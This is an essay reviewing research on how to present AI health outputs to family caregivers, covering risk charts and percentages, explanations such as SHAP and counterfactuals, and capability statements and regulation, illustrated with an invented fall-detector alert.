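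### Which charts people like, and which they can read

Researchers who ask people about charts get conflicting answers. *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* (Swirska, London and colleagues, 2026) reports on online workshops with four family carers, two people with dementia and six health professionals in the UK. The participants discussed how to tell someone with dementia about the risk of a crisis that leads to psychiatric admission or urgent support at home. Earlier research on more than 25,000 patient records found predictors of such crises, but nobody has yet built a tool to calculate a person's risk.

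The participants preferred bar and pie charts, and their favourite was a doughnut with the percentage in the middle. They often found icon arrays confusing and line graphs too complex. They preferred percentages, numbers out of 100 and the labels "high", "medium" and "low" to decimals or fractions. One person with dementia could follow pie charts but said, "I don't know whether I will later on."

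The leaflet that came out of the workshops combines a doughnut chart with phrases such as "high risk" and "top 10%". A relative could easily read "top 10%" as a 10% chance of a crisis, when it means that the patient's risk is higher than most other patients'. The participants commented on drafts of the leaflet, but the researchers did not test what readers understood from it.

Participants in a focus group study in the Netherlands preferred icon arrays to bar graphs (Richter, Giroldi and colleagues, 2025, *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*). The study included six people with limited health literacy, meaning they have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. Eleven experts and eight general practitioners (GPs) met in separate groups. Most of the six found "small risk" or "high risk" too ambiguous without a number, and they liked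 numbers better with pictures. But one GP with about 40 years' experience thought icon arrays were often too abstract for people who struggle with the idea of risk.

Some GPs compared medical risks with everyday ones, such as being hit by a bus. The six participants did not find this useful, and some couldn't see what falling off a bicycle had to do with a disease or side effect. Several did not want every risk in detail. One man said that once a doctor mentions a blood clot, "you're already scared" and you stop listening. A better chart won't help someone who has stopped listening, so the participants' advice to give information in steps, with more detail for those who want it, may matter more than the choice between bars and icons. A phone could show a brief alert first, with the figures one tap away.

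The workshops and focus groups collected opinions. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (Bradley, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) also tested performance, in an online survey of 858 people in the UK. Most were pregnant women or parents, and 87 were health professionals or others with a stake in maternity care. Each person saw risks in one of seven randomly assigned formats: arrays of 10 or 100 figures, arrays of 10 or 100 circles, bar charts, pie charts or words. They had to pick the larger risk in each of four pairs.

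People did well with every format. The array of 100 figures scored highest, with 97.5% correct on average, but the next best format scored 95.8%, and with only 101 to 136 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. However, when people compared 2% with 4%, 15% of those who saw ten figures chose wrongly, as did 2% of those who saw 100. An array of ten shows 2% as a fifth of one figure, which is easy to misread.

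Participants who answered none or only two of the four numeracy questions correctly preferred the array of ten figures, but performed worse with it than with the array of 100. Designers who asked them which they liked would have chosen the wrong chart. These groups were small, since 70% of participants answered all four questions correctly and 86% had a university education. The survey therefore can't show which format is best for people with poor numeracy, who need the help most. Picking the larger of two risks is also much easier than deciding whether 16% is enough to get in the car.

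### Objections and replies

Replacing percentages with words, as one Twente caregiver suggested, would bring back the ambiguity that numbers are supposed to remove. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes evidence that a person often interprets a word like "likely" consistently, but that different people interpret it quite differently. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research on the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Being able to consult the table defining these terms made people's interpretations only slightly more consistent with it.

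Official scales for translating probability words into numbers also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three, in which "likely" means 66–90% (EFSA), 66–100% (IPCC) and 60–90% (NATO).

Defenders of the number can reply that a label should go beside it, so readers can see what the label stands for. Current decision aids often fall short of this. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* audited 198 aids and found that 49 relied on words alone in at least one section and only 68 gave a time frame. Some of the confusion over health numbers may therefore come from poor presentation that designers already know how to improve.

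Other evidence suggests that format may matter less than its advocates hope. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomised trials in which changing how the numbers appeared had no effect on how well students and consumers understood summaries of medical research. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker argue that each format is better for some goals and worse for others, so designers must first decide what they want readers to do. This is sensible advice, but it makes the view hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any failure to a mismatch between format and goal. A trial in which caregivers read alerts and decided what to do would be a fairer test than more surveys of which chart people like.

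The most serious objection is that a clear chart can display a wrong number. Suppose a detector marks its alerts "80%" but only half of them are real. An icon array with 80 coloured figures would make the wrong number easier to understand and probably easier to believe. The Twente caregiver who took 80% so seriously could not know whether 80% of such alerts were real. Sharma and colleagues warn that the system could misclassify behaviour and that relying on it too heavily could lead to wrong decisions about care.

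Defenders of the number can answer that reasons, warnings and a clinician's advice can all be wrong too, and that a number can at least be checked. A health service can compare "80% of these alerts are real" with its records, but nobody can prove "very reliable" false. This is a good reply, but it only works if someone does the checking. The daughter can hardly do it herself, because at the rates in the fall-detector example she would need nearly three years to collect 59 alarms.

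There is also little evidence on whether better formats bring trust closer to accuracy. In the second part of the review by Ancker and colleagues, only 16 findings concern trust, compared with 282 on how large or worrying a chance seems. For most formats, there was too little evidence to say whether they affect trust at all.

### The fall alert, rewritten

The daughter's alert might look like this, with the invented figures from the fall-detector example:

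> **Possible fall: living room, 3.10 pm today**
>
> For people who fall about as often as your mother, 16% of these alarms are real falls and 84% are false alarms.
>
> On an average day, her chance of a fall is 1%.

The alert no longer includes the 95% because that was only the detector's sensitivity. The new percentage answers her question, and the wording specifies the event, the day and the group of people the figure is based on. Giving both the 16% and the 84% avoids emphasising only the good or the bad possibility. The comparison with an average day should make 16% harder to dismiss as low. Percentages suit this alert better than frequencies because "1 in 100" could make the everyday risk seem larger than "1%" does.

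There is no "high risk" or "low risk" label, since the right response depends on how far away the caregiver is and who else can check. The designers could add a doughnut chart or an array of 100 figures underneath, once they had tested both on caregivers.

The rewritten alert should give her a more accurate idea of how reliable the detector is overall, which would reduce the average gap. But every alarm would carry the same 16%, so her discrimination would stay at zero. To raise it, the system would have to calculate a separate, well-calibrated chance for each alarm, perhaps 60% for one and 4% for the next.

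## The case for explaining the reasons behind an output

Researchers in *explainable AI*, which aims to make AI outputs understandable, would tell the daughter what the detector picked up each time instead of giving her the same 16% with every alarm.

Suppose a caregiver gets a message at noon about her mother, who lives alone. It could read "Possible problem: 92%" or "She has not left the bedroom since 9". The caregiver can do little with the first message except believe or doubt it, but she can compare the second with what she knows. If her mother has a cold and planned to stay in bed, probably nothing is wrong. If her mother always walks the dog at 10, the caregiver has good reason to worry. The second message also helps her decide what to do, such as ringing the phone beside the bed.

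The argument works best when caregivers know things the system doesn't, as they often do about daily life at home. It is much weaker for medical images. A husband who learns that a system flagged his wife's lung scan because of a faint shadow can't judge how often such shadows mean cancer.

Clinicians use reasons in this way. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy. Its developers first gave clinicians only the prediction, to find out what the clinicians would ask. In one case, three clinicians had just examined an infant and seen no signs of the condition when the system put the risk at 8%. The clinicians pointed at the screen and compared what the system had detected with what they had observed. This surprised the developers, who had expected questions about how the model worked internally.

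### The main formats

The table shows how each format might look in a fall alert. All the examples are invented.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature contributions | Thud: +31 points. No movement afterwards: +27 points. |
| Similar case | These readings closely match a recorded fall in the training data. |
| Counterfactual | If she had moved within five minutes, there would have been no alert. |
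| "How" explanation | The detector compares sound and movement with recordings of known falls. |
| "Why" explanation | This looks like a fall and not a dropped object, because nobody has moved since the thud. |
| Narrative text | "There was a heavy thud at 3.10 pm. Your mother is usually up and about then, but the sensors have picked up no movement since." |

*Feature contributions* divide a prediction among the model's inputs, which engineers call features. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. It starts from a baseline case, adds the real inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the size of each change depends on the order in which inputs are added, SHAP averages over every possible order.

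A hypothetical fall detector has only two inputs, a thud and a period of stillness. It gives a 2% chance of a fall with neither, 10% with a thud alone, 6% with stillness alone and 60% with both.

| Order of adding the inputs | Thud adds | Stillness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thud, then stillness | 10 − 2 = 8 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Stillness, then thud | 60 − 6 = 54 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average (SHAP) | 31 | 27 |

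The averages add up to 58 points, the difference between 60% and the 2% baseline. A simpler method, Occlusion-1, changes one input at a time back to its baseline value. It would credit the thud with 60 − 6 = 54 points and the stillness with 60 − 10 = 50. Each figure has a clear meaning, since the chance without the thud would have been 54 points lower. But together they add up to 104 points, more than the whole prediction.

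A *similar case* is useful only to someone who can judge the similarity. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a tool that let physicians compare normal and abnormal chest X-rays, as they often already did when making a decision. Most caregivers couldn't do this with X-rays, but a daughter caring for her mother might learn a lot from the output "today looks like 3 March" if she remembers that her mother had flu that day.

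A *counterfactual* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In an example from *Imaginative Thought*, a bank's system refuses a loan, and the customer learns that the loan would have been approved if they had asked for $2,000 less.

A "how" explanation describes the process that led to an output. A "why" explanation compares the output with an alternative, because people who ask why something happened usually mean "why this and not something else?" The daughter may want to know why the system reported a possible fall and not a dropped saucepan, or why it treats her mother as being at home. These questions need different answers, so she needs a way to tell the system which one she is asking.

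Language models can combine these formats in ordinary prose and answer follow-up questions. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) treated the formats as building blocks for designers to combine. They listed twelve that people can understand without technical knowledge, including simple decision rules, and tried them out as prototype cards with 32 lay people.

The law does not settle which to use. Patients in the European Union have legal grounds to seek an explanation of an AI-driven medical recommendation, but *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that neither relevant law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires.

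### Why the advice makes sense

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that most explainable AI answers the wrong question for the people who have to act. In their example, a system recommends changing a patient's medication. A SHAP display might show "kidney function +0.15", which answers "How did the algorithm decide?" A practitioner wants to know "Why does this make sense?", and the answer involves the patient's condition and the usual rules of care.

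They propose "Explanatory AI", which would usually rely on language models, to answer this second question. It differs from the usual approach in five ways.

| Dimension | Usual explainable AI | Explanatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking how the model works | Helping a person understand advice and act on it |
| Communication | Fixed charts and scores | Dialogue in plain language, with images or video |
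| Epistemic stance (standard of accuracy) | Close match with the model's calculations | Sense in context, with less detail but no false reasons |
| Adaptivity | Same output for everyone | Adjustment to knowledge, language and disability |
| Cognitive design | Complete information at once | An amount and order that the reader can take in |

Meske and colleagues would keep technical explanations, which developers and auditors still need. A hospital could use SHAP to check a model and plain language to explain the model's advice.

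The researchers interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, whom they also observed at work, and six AI experts from their own professional network. None of the twelve took part as a family caregiver. The nursing staff never asked how an algorithm worked. They wanted explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague and related to the patient in front of them. When they were busy they wanted only the conclusion, but they would accept more detail on a quiet evening shift.

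This is weak support for a theory about AI outputs. Much of what the staff asked for was help with paperwork, translation and practical tasks, such as a video on applying a bandage. These requests are little help in predicting how anyone would respond to a risk score. The researchers also took the five dimensions from earlier literature and then sorted the interviews under them, so it is less surprising that the interviews fitted.

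*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) supports the basic contrast with a reanalysis of separate interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. Caregivers are even less likely than clinicians to want the technical details, though neither study asked any caregivers.

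### Two experiments with lay users

Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, tested whether lay people trust some reasons more than others. They showed 750 healthy UK adults a three-minute video of a symptom-checking chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. Some participants saw no explanation. The rest saw a single sentence, which for migraine was one of these:

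- the most important symptoms: "because you have a headache that came on slowly and you feel nauseous"
- the number of similar cases: "8,217 people with your symptoms were diagnosed with a Migraine"
- a counterfactual: "If you didn't feel sick I'd have suggested you have a tension headache"

The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either disease (*P* = .65 for migraine and .09 for temporal arteritis), even though one of the options was no explanation. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that the whole video may have worked as an explanation, because everyone watched the chatbot ask about symptoms and then describe the disease.

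The participants' comments suggest another reason. Of the 195 people who commented, 59 were afraid that the chatbot had missed something more serious. A counterfactual about migraine doesn't help a reader who is worried about a stroke, because she needs to know why it isn't a stroke, and a fixed sentence can't be adapted to her worry. Today's language models could prompt her to say what she is worried about, so the result may not apply to them.

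The experiment also can't show whether reasons help people spot mistakes. A doctor had checked the materials for medical accuracy, so participants had no wrong diagnosis to reject. An explanation that made people trust every diagnosis more would have looked like a success.

Lay people may like counterfactuals better than this experiment suggests. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and "patient proxies" both valued explanations about causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. The proxies may not have been patients' relatives, and people can be satisfied with an explanation without judging the diagnosis well, so this is only tentative evidence.

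Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested explanations of risk scores from QCancer, a cancer risk prediction tool, with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. One fictional patient, a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had indigestion and difficulty swallowing, had a predicted 31.9% risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer. Each participant saw SHAP contributions as a chart for some patients, and Occlusion-1 contributions as either a chart or text for others.

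Members of the public rated their understanding of the text at 6.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.62 for the SHAP chart and 5.49 for the Occlusion-1 chart. They also trusted the text more than the SHAP chart (5.41 versus 4.82). Occlusion-1, the simpler method, had no advantage for them as a chart, so the wording seems to have mattered more than the mathematics. However, there was no text version of SHAP, because the researchers could not find a faithful way to put it into readable words. Medical students also felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart, but they did about as well with the Occlusion-1 chart as with the text.

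Participants could feel they understood an explanation without understanding it. Rago and colleagues asked them which of four descriptions explained the percentages they had just seen. Members of the public chose correctly about 32% of the time for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1, where guessing would give 25%. Yet 72% of them had correctly named the most important factor for at least three of their four patients, so they could often identify that factor without knowing what its percentage meant.

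The explanation of the 65-year-old's risk shows how confusing these percentages can be. In the text version, difficulty swallowing raised her risk by 30.793%, her age by 28.743%, and three other factors by smaller amounts. The five increases add up to about 111 percentage points, but her total risk was only 31.9%. A relative who added them up would be at least as confused as the daughter who was given an unexplained "95%". A short list of reasons in order of importance, without percentages, would probably be better for a caregiver.

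### Sensor facts against confidence scores

*Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 23 people aged 65 to 78. Eleven couples took part, each made up of a person with mild cognitive impairment and their caregiver, along with one person who took part alone. Participants looked at storyboards in which someone asked a household robot why it had given a reminder or an emergency alert.

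The robot gave four kinds of answer. In a scenario about smoke in the kitchen, it referred to an earlier conversation about a stove left on, to the smoke detector and a high temperature, or to food left cooking while the person was in the laundry room. The fourth was "I'm about 95% confident that I detected smoke in the kitchen."

Sensor facts received the largest share of positive ratings in emergencies, and earlier conversations received the largest share for routine reminders. Confidence scores came last in both. One caregiver responded to a robot that was "92% confident" by saying, "I want to know based on what." Another participant thought the number made the robot sound overconfident. A few people, some with technical backgrounds, were more open to numbers if the robot put them in context or grouped them into ranges.

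One woman said that if a system alerted her only that her husband might have fallen, she would worry but not know what to do. If the alert added that the system had detected "a loud thud and then no movement for like five minutes", she would drop everything, because she would know that it wasn't a false alarm.

Her example supports giving reasons, but a reason can also mislead her. If a detector sends an alarm only when stillness follows a thud, every false alarm comes with the same convincing reason. The 16% already accounts for the thud, so she would be counting it twice if she treated it as extra evidence. A reason helps her tell true alarms from false ones only if it differs between alarms or if she can add something she knows, such as that her husband was moving furniture.

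The study measured what people liked, not whether they could recognise a wrong alert. All but one of the sessions were with couples, so partners may have influenced each other's answers. The alerts were imaginary, and Mathur and colleagues do not treat the ratings of such a small group as statistical evidence.

These reactions seem to contradict those of the Twente caregivers, most of whom liked a reliability percentage on a fall alert. The most likely explanation is that the percentage was used differently. In Mathur's storyboards, the robot answered "why?" with only a percentage, which doesn't give a reason. The Twente mock-up showed the percentage beside the time and place of the fall and the parent's current state, to indicate how likely the alert was to be correct.

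Mathur's caregivers were also older than the Twente caregivers and lived with the person they cared for, so they could usually check on that person themselves. With samples this small, chance could also explain much of the difference in results. A fairer test would show the same caregivers alerts with a reason, a number, both or neither.

The choice of number may also matter. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants, who made better decisions when shown the system's record on similar past cases, but not when shown its overall accuracy. The paper draws lessons for physicians, but the finding suggests a number that caregivers might accept as a reason, such as "of the last 20 alarms like this one, 12 were real falls".

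However, combining numbers and reasons may not work. Meske and colleagues cite research in which giving people numerical and verbal explanations together increased blind trust in AI.

### Language models that explain medical results

Language models already write explanations for lay readers, and people generally like them. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared original medical notes with AI-written explanations in five scenarios. They preferred the AI version in 70% of their responses and the original in 21%. They answered 98% of factual questions about the content correctly. Preference for the AI version was weakest when it explained chronic migraine to a teenager.

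A similar app could help a caregiver understand a hospital letter. But explaining a note is easier than justifying a prediction, because the note already contains the facts and the language model only has to reword them. Someone can find errors in the rewording by comparing it with the original.

Patients also use chatbots after short consultations to put their doctors' brief or technical explanations into plainer language, according to interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Most participants felt that AI had strengthened their trust in their doctors, or at least not weakened it. But a chatbot that wasn't in the consultation has to fill any gaps from general medical knowledge, so the reasons it gives may not be the doctor's.

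Explaining a wrong AI output can help or harm. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, some people switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which fluent explanations of wrong answers reduced accuracy by about 21%, though not among physicians.

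### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. Meske and colleagues call this fidelity and list it separately from four other qualities: plausibility (the explanation makes sense to the reader), truthfulness (its facts are correct), validity in its field (it agrees with accepted professional knowledge) and actionability (it supports a responsible decision). An explanation can have all four of these qualities and still not be faithful.

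Suppose the daughter's alert reads "No movement since 3.10 pm" while her mother is asleep in her armchair. The statement is true and sounds like a good reason to suspect a fall, but it is unfaithful because the detector reacted mainly to a strong vibration in the floor. If the alert had mentioned the vibration, the daughter might have remembered the roadworks outside and realised it was a false alarm.

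The missing movement can help the daughter decide whether her mother needs help, even if the detector didn't use it to produce the alert. To judge the alert itself, she needs to know what actually triggered it.

Readers can also draw a false conclusion from a faithful explanation. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a system that identifies a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An explanation tool shows low blood pressure as the biggest contributor. A clinician may conclude that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. That could be true, but the tool has shown only that the model's prediction depended on blood pressure, not what caused the low reading.

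People's preference for simple explanations makes this worse. Woodcock and colleagues describe an older experiment about a woman with weight gain, tiredness and nausea. Participants preferred to explain her symptoms by pregnancy alone rather than by three separate causes. A caregiver may likewise find one simple reason more convincing than an accurate account of the fifteen inputs that QCancer used in the cancer experiment.

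A simplified explanation can still be faithful. Rago and colleagues showed only the six most important of those inputs, which is acceptable by Meske's standard if the remaining reasons are correct. Adding a reason that the model did not use is never acceptable. This is a particular risk with language models, because they can write a convincing account even when they haven't been given the inputs' real contributions.

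Users can't be expected to notice when an explanation misstates the model's reasoning. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, several clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their own understanding of the case. One doctor preferred a version because "it fits with my ground truth". That is a reasonable way to judge whether an explanation is plausible, but a false account of the model's reasoning could fit just as well.

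Developers are better able to check, because they can run the detector again on the same afternoon's data without the thud. If the score drops sharply, the thud mattered. If it barely changes, the thud may be irrelevant, or another input may have been enough on its own, so developers also need to try removing several inputs at once. When a language model writes the final text, they also have to compare each sentence with the results of these tests.

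### The fall alert with reasons

An alert in this style could read:

> **Possible fall: living room, 3.10 pm today**
>
> The sensors picked up a heavy thud, then no movement for five minutes. The front door has not opened since noon, so your mother is probably at home. If she had moved after the thud, you would not have received this alert.

The daughter can now use what she knows, perhaps that her mother naps in the living room at three or that a heavy picture was hanging loosely there. The line about the front door addresses an innocent explanation she would probably think of, that her mother is out. She learns from the counterfactual what the alarm depends on, so she can relax if a neighbour hears her mother walking about.

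The text is short because Mathur's participants wanted emergency alerts to be direct. They liked the idea of more detail on request, so a button could open the sensor record. The designers would have to agree with the mother on what that record includes, since her daughter could use it to track her movements around the flat.

This version leaves out the 16%. A thud followed by silence sounds almost conclusive, and the daughter would not learn from the alert that five out of six such alarms are false.

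## The case for stating what the system can and cannot do

The daughter sees a number or a reason only when the detector sends an alert. If her mother slides slowly off a chair and the sensors miss it, nothing appears on the phone, so redesigning the alert can't help. The daughter needs to know beforehand that the detector misses some falls, so that she keeps up her evening phone call.

This is the best argument for a *capability statement*, a short description of what a system can and cannot do, which people read before they depend on it. For a caregiver, it should answer five questions:

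- What is the system for? A detector that reports falls can't show whether her mother is becoming unsteady.
- What can't it detect? There may be no sensor in the bathroom.
- On whom did the developers test it? A detector that works well for healthy volunteers who fall onto mats on purpose may work badly for a woman in her eighties.
- How often is it wrong in each direction? The daughter needs to know about both missed falls and false alarms.
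- Who checks it? If staff at a call centre have already rung the flat and got no answer, an alarm is more worrying than one that nobody has looked at.

The answers also help her plan. If the bathroom has no sensor, she can have a pull cord fitted there before anything goes wrong.

### What patients and caregivers want to know

Patients have asked for most of these items. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on three text-based online focus groups held with 42 American patients in late 2022. The participants read about four AI tools for heart care, including a smartwatch that monitors heart rhythm and a stethoscope that classifies murmurs. They wanted to know each tool's name, purpose, maker, training data, performance, limits and risks. They also asked who oversaw it, who could share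 or sell their data, how it would affect their doctor's decisions, how it compared with usual care and what it would cost them.

Several of these items affected their trust: the maker's reputation, evidence of accuracy, regulatory approval, the handling of their data and, as came up repeatedly, whether their own care team had reviewed the result and agreed with it. One person wanted to know that "people like me have been represented in the tests". Test results from similar patients are better grounds for trust than the maker's reputation, because they bear directly on whether an output is likely to be right. A respected company can still make a poor tool. The group was unusually well educated, with 34 of the 42 holding at least a bachelor's degree.

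*Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) examines trust in computer perception tools, which infer someone's mood, behaviour or symptoms from a phone or wearable device. The researchers interviewed 20 adolescents, most of whom had a condition such as autism or anxiety, along with 20 parents, 20 clinicians and 20 developers. They sorted what people said about trust into five criteria and counted who raised each one.

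| Criterion | An output earns trust if it... | All 80 people | The 20 caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with what people know | fits their own beliefs and experience | 17 | 1 |
| | fits other sources they trust | 22 | 8 |
| Rigorous development | comes from a model with open, extensive and representative training | 13 | 5 |
| | comes from a model with proven accuracy | 19 | 3 |
| Explainability | comes with the inputs that contributed to it | 7 | 4 |
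| | rests on clear criteria | 11 | 2 |
| Allowance for complexity | reflects how complicated illness can be | 10 | 1 |
| | reflects differences in patients' symptoms | 3 | 1 |
| Supporting role | helps clinicians' judgement without replacing it | 12 | 5 |

A low count means only that few people brought the point up, not that the others disagreed. Rai and colleagues worried most about people trusting outputs that match their existing beliefs, because those people will trust a wrong output whenever they share its mistake. Only one caregiver mentioned this criterion, while eight wanted agreement with another trusted source, such as a doctor. One would believe a result about their child only after a second or third opinion had confirmed it.

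That habit is safer, but Rai and colleagues point out that endorsement by a respected person or institution can mislead people if nobody has properly tested the tool. With published test results, a parent would not have to rely only on a hunch or a famous name.

*Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* (Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 American family caregivers of people with dementia who were receiving hospice care, and with nine hospice staff. One caregiver thought AI could provide health education and support, but wanted clear limits that kept its role separate from the nurse's and the chaplain's. A staff member wanted to know how the developers had created an algorithm and asked, "did it look at our population?" People who are dying with dementia may differ a great deal from the patients on whom an algorithm is typically tested.

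Another caregiver said a recommendation from the hospice team would be a "seal of approval". This suggests that a good time to give families a capability statement is when someone they already trust introduces the tool. However, most people in these three studies were discussing tools they had never used, so their answers show what they want to know, but not whether knowing it would help them recognise a wrong output.

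### When a screening result looks like a diagnosis

A system's purpose can be the hardest thing to convey. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening*, interviewed 24 people aged 60 or over, seven family caregivers and five clinicians in China. They watched a video in which either a person or a conversational AI gave tests of memory and thinking, which can help detect conditions like Alzheimer's disease.

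Some older people and caregivers were eager for the AI to give an immediate diagnosis. The clinicians thought designers should strictly prohibit this, because a diagnosis depends on several examinations, sometimes including brain scans. They feared that people would take a screening result as a diagnosis anyway. To avoid this, one clinician suggested saying that the person may have early signs of cognitive decline and should see a doctor soon.

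Nobody in the study received a result from the AI, so the researchers could not observe whether anyone would confuse the two. The fear is still reasonable because one participant said, "Digital things do not lie to anybody."

The interviews also revealed limits that depend on how people use the tool. Some participants wanted to take the test monthly, weekly or even daily, and one hoped to improve their score by practising. The clinicians generally recommended 6 to 12 months between tests for people at risk, because practice makes the results inaccurate. Hu and colleagues add that a caregiver who gives too much help during the test can invalidate it. A statement for this tool would therefore need instructions not to repeat the test too soon or help with the answers, which a statement for a fall detector wouldn't need.

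### Introductions, labels, model cards and warnings

The shortest format is an introduction of a few sentences that people see once, before they start. Ventura and colleagues compared five such introductions in their skin-lesion experiment. An introduction takes little time to read, but a caregiver may have forgotten it by the time an alert arrives.

A label can state what a system can and cannot do, and it stays with the product. Designers have modelled some AI labels on the nutrition labels on food, mostly for engineers and clinicians to use. In the heart-AI focus groups, 33 of the 42 patients thought that AI software needed labels. Others doubted that labels would work. One pointed out that many people don't understand everything on a nutrition label, and another thought that a label might oversimplify. Some preferred a consent form tied to the condition under treatment, a video, a visit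 summary or a conversation with their care team.

A *model card* is a longer document in which developers describe a model's intended use, training data, test results and known weaknesses. Few caregivers would understand much of the technical version. Stroud and colleagues suggest a label with brief facts, followed by a more detailed handout for those who want it, but they did not test this arrangement.

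The other format is a warning that appears only when an input is unusual. The low reliability score in the skin-lesion experiment had the same purpose, but a caregiver would probably get more from a description of what is unusual than from a score. If the daughter reads "Two people seem to be moving about in the flat, so this alarm is less reliable than usual", she can check by asking whether her mother has a visitor.

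Because a warning of this kind varies from alert to alert, it could directly help a caregiver tell reliable alerts from unreliable ones. The other formats can help her do this only if she works out for herself when a stated limit applies.

### Why the same notice informs a doctor and reassures a patient

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) offers a framework for predicting how different readers will respond. It uses *trustworthiness cue* to mean anything in a system that influences trust, from an accuracy figure to a sleek design. People can process a cue *systematically*, by examining and reasoning about the information, or *heuristically*, by applying a rule of thumb such as "experts approved it, so it must be good". They tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to reason.

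Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary symptom checker that suggests a diagnosis and lists the symptoms behind it. Jessie, a doctor, can judge whether those symptoms support the diagnosis, so the list helps Jessie catch mistakes. Eric, a patient, can't judge this and may assume the app is competent just because it gives an explanation, which would make him less likely to suspect a mistake.

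For users like Eric, they recommend a short overview of the data sources, the company's principles and a certificate from its internal review board. They think this would bring his trust close to the app's real quality, because following an authority is a sound rule of thumb here. This seems to overrate the certificate, because a company's own board has an interest in the product. If the board approved good and bad apps alike, Eric would trust both equally.

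Their framework includes a test that would expose the problem by changing the model's quality and checking whether users' trust changes with it. They also favour cues that are expensive for a company to produce, such as certification from an established review board, because these are harder to fake.

The same difference could arise with the fall detector. A nurse who reads "tested on 400 people" may ask who they were, while the daughter may only notice that 400 is a large number. "None of the 400 had a dog" is more useful to her, because she knows her mother has one. A caregiver can reason about a limit without technical training if it concerns something she can see for herself.

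### What regulators recommend and require

In June 2024, the US, Canadian and UK regulators issued joint guidance, available as both FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* and MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). It includes caregivers among the users who should receive clear information. The regulators recommend that manufacturers describe:

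- the device's medical purpose, intended users and target population
- its performance, benefits and risks
- known biases and ways in which it fails
- groups of patients who are not well represented in the data
- situations in which the input won't match the data used to develop and test the device.

The regulators also suggest on-screen warnings during high-risk steps or when certain inputs or outputs appear. Together, their suggestions cover nearly everything in the daughter's five questions. But they offer the principles only as "considerations", and recommend plain language only "in some cases". For caregivers, plain language seems appropriate in every case.

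European Union law contains firmer duties. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to write instructions that the intended user will readily understand. Where appropriate, a device for lay people must also warn them when it has failed to give a valid result. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires instructions for high-risk systems to cover their purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. However, those instructions are for "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system privately, so a hospital would have a right to them but the daughter might not.

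The UK is still revising its rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, reported on public and professional views in June 2026. Its evidence included online workshops with 26 people, nine of them unpaid carers. Participants across the groups wanted plain-language information, a person to speak to and the chance to opt out. They considered accountability for harm more important than a technical explanation. The carers also suggested clear benchmarks, oversight by health professionals and a way to stop a system that was doing harm.

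The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) issued its final recommendations in September, and the government has not yet responded. According to the trade publication HTN, the recommendations include transparency for device users.

### Unread notices, averages and unknown limits

One objection is that people don't read notices. Liao and Sundar observe that users often recognise that they should examine certain features but rarely do. Caregivers have less time than most, and one 78-year-old in the hospice interviews worried that an AI tool would take up more of their time and add to their responsibilities.

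Designers can keep the statement short and show each limit when it matters. If a warning about visitors appears only when the sensors pick up a second person, the daughter is less likely to start swiping it away. Missed falls produce no alert to attach a warning to, so a monthly message could help instead: "No alarms this month. The detector misses about 5% of falls, so please keep ringing your mother."

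Average accuracy is also a poor guide to a single case. A clinician who also developed such tools told Rai and colleagues that an algorithm trained on thousands of good records could still "lead you on a wrong path" with a specific patient. The daughter likewise can't tell from the system's average accuracy whether a particular alarm is correct.

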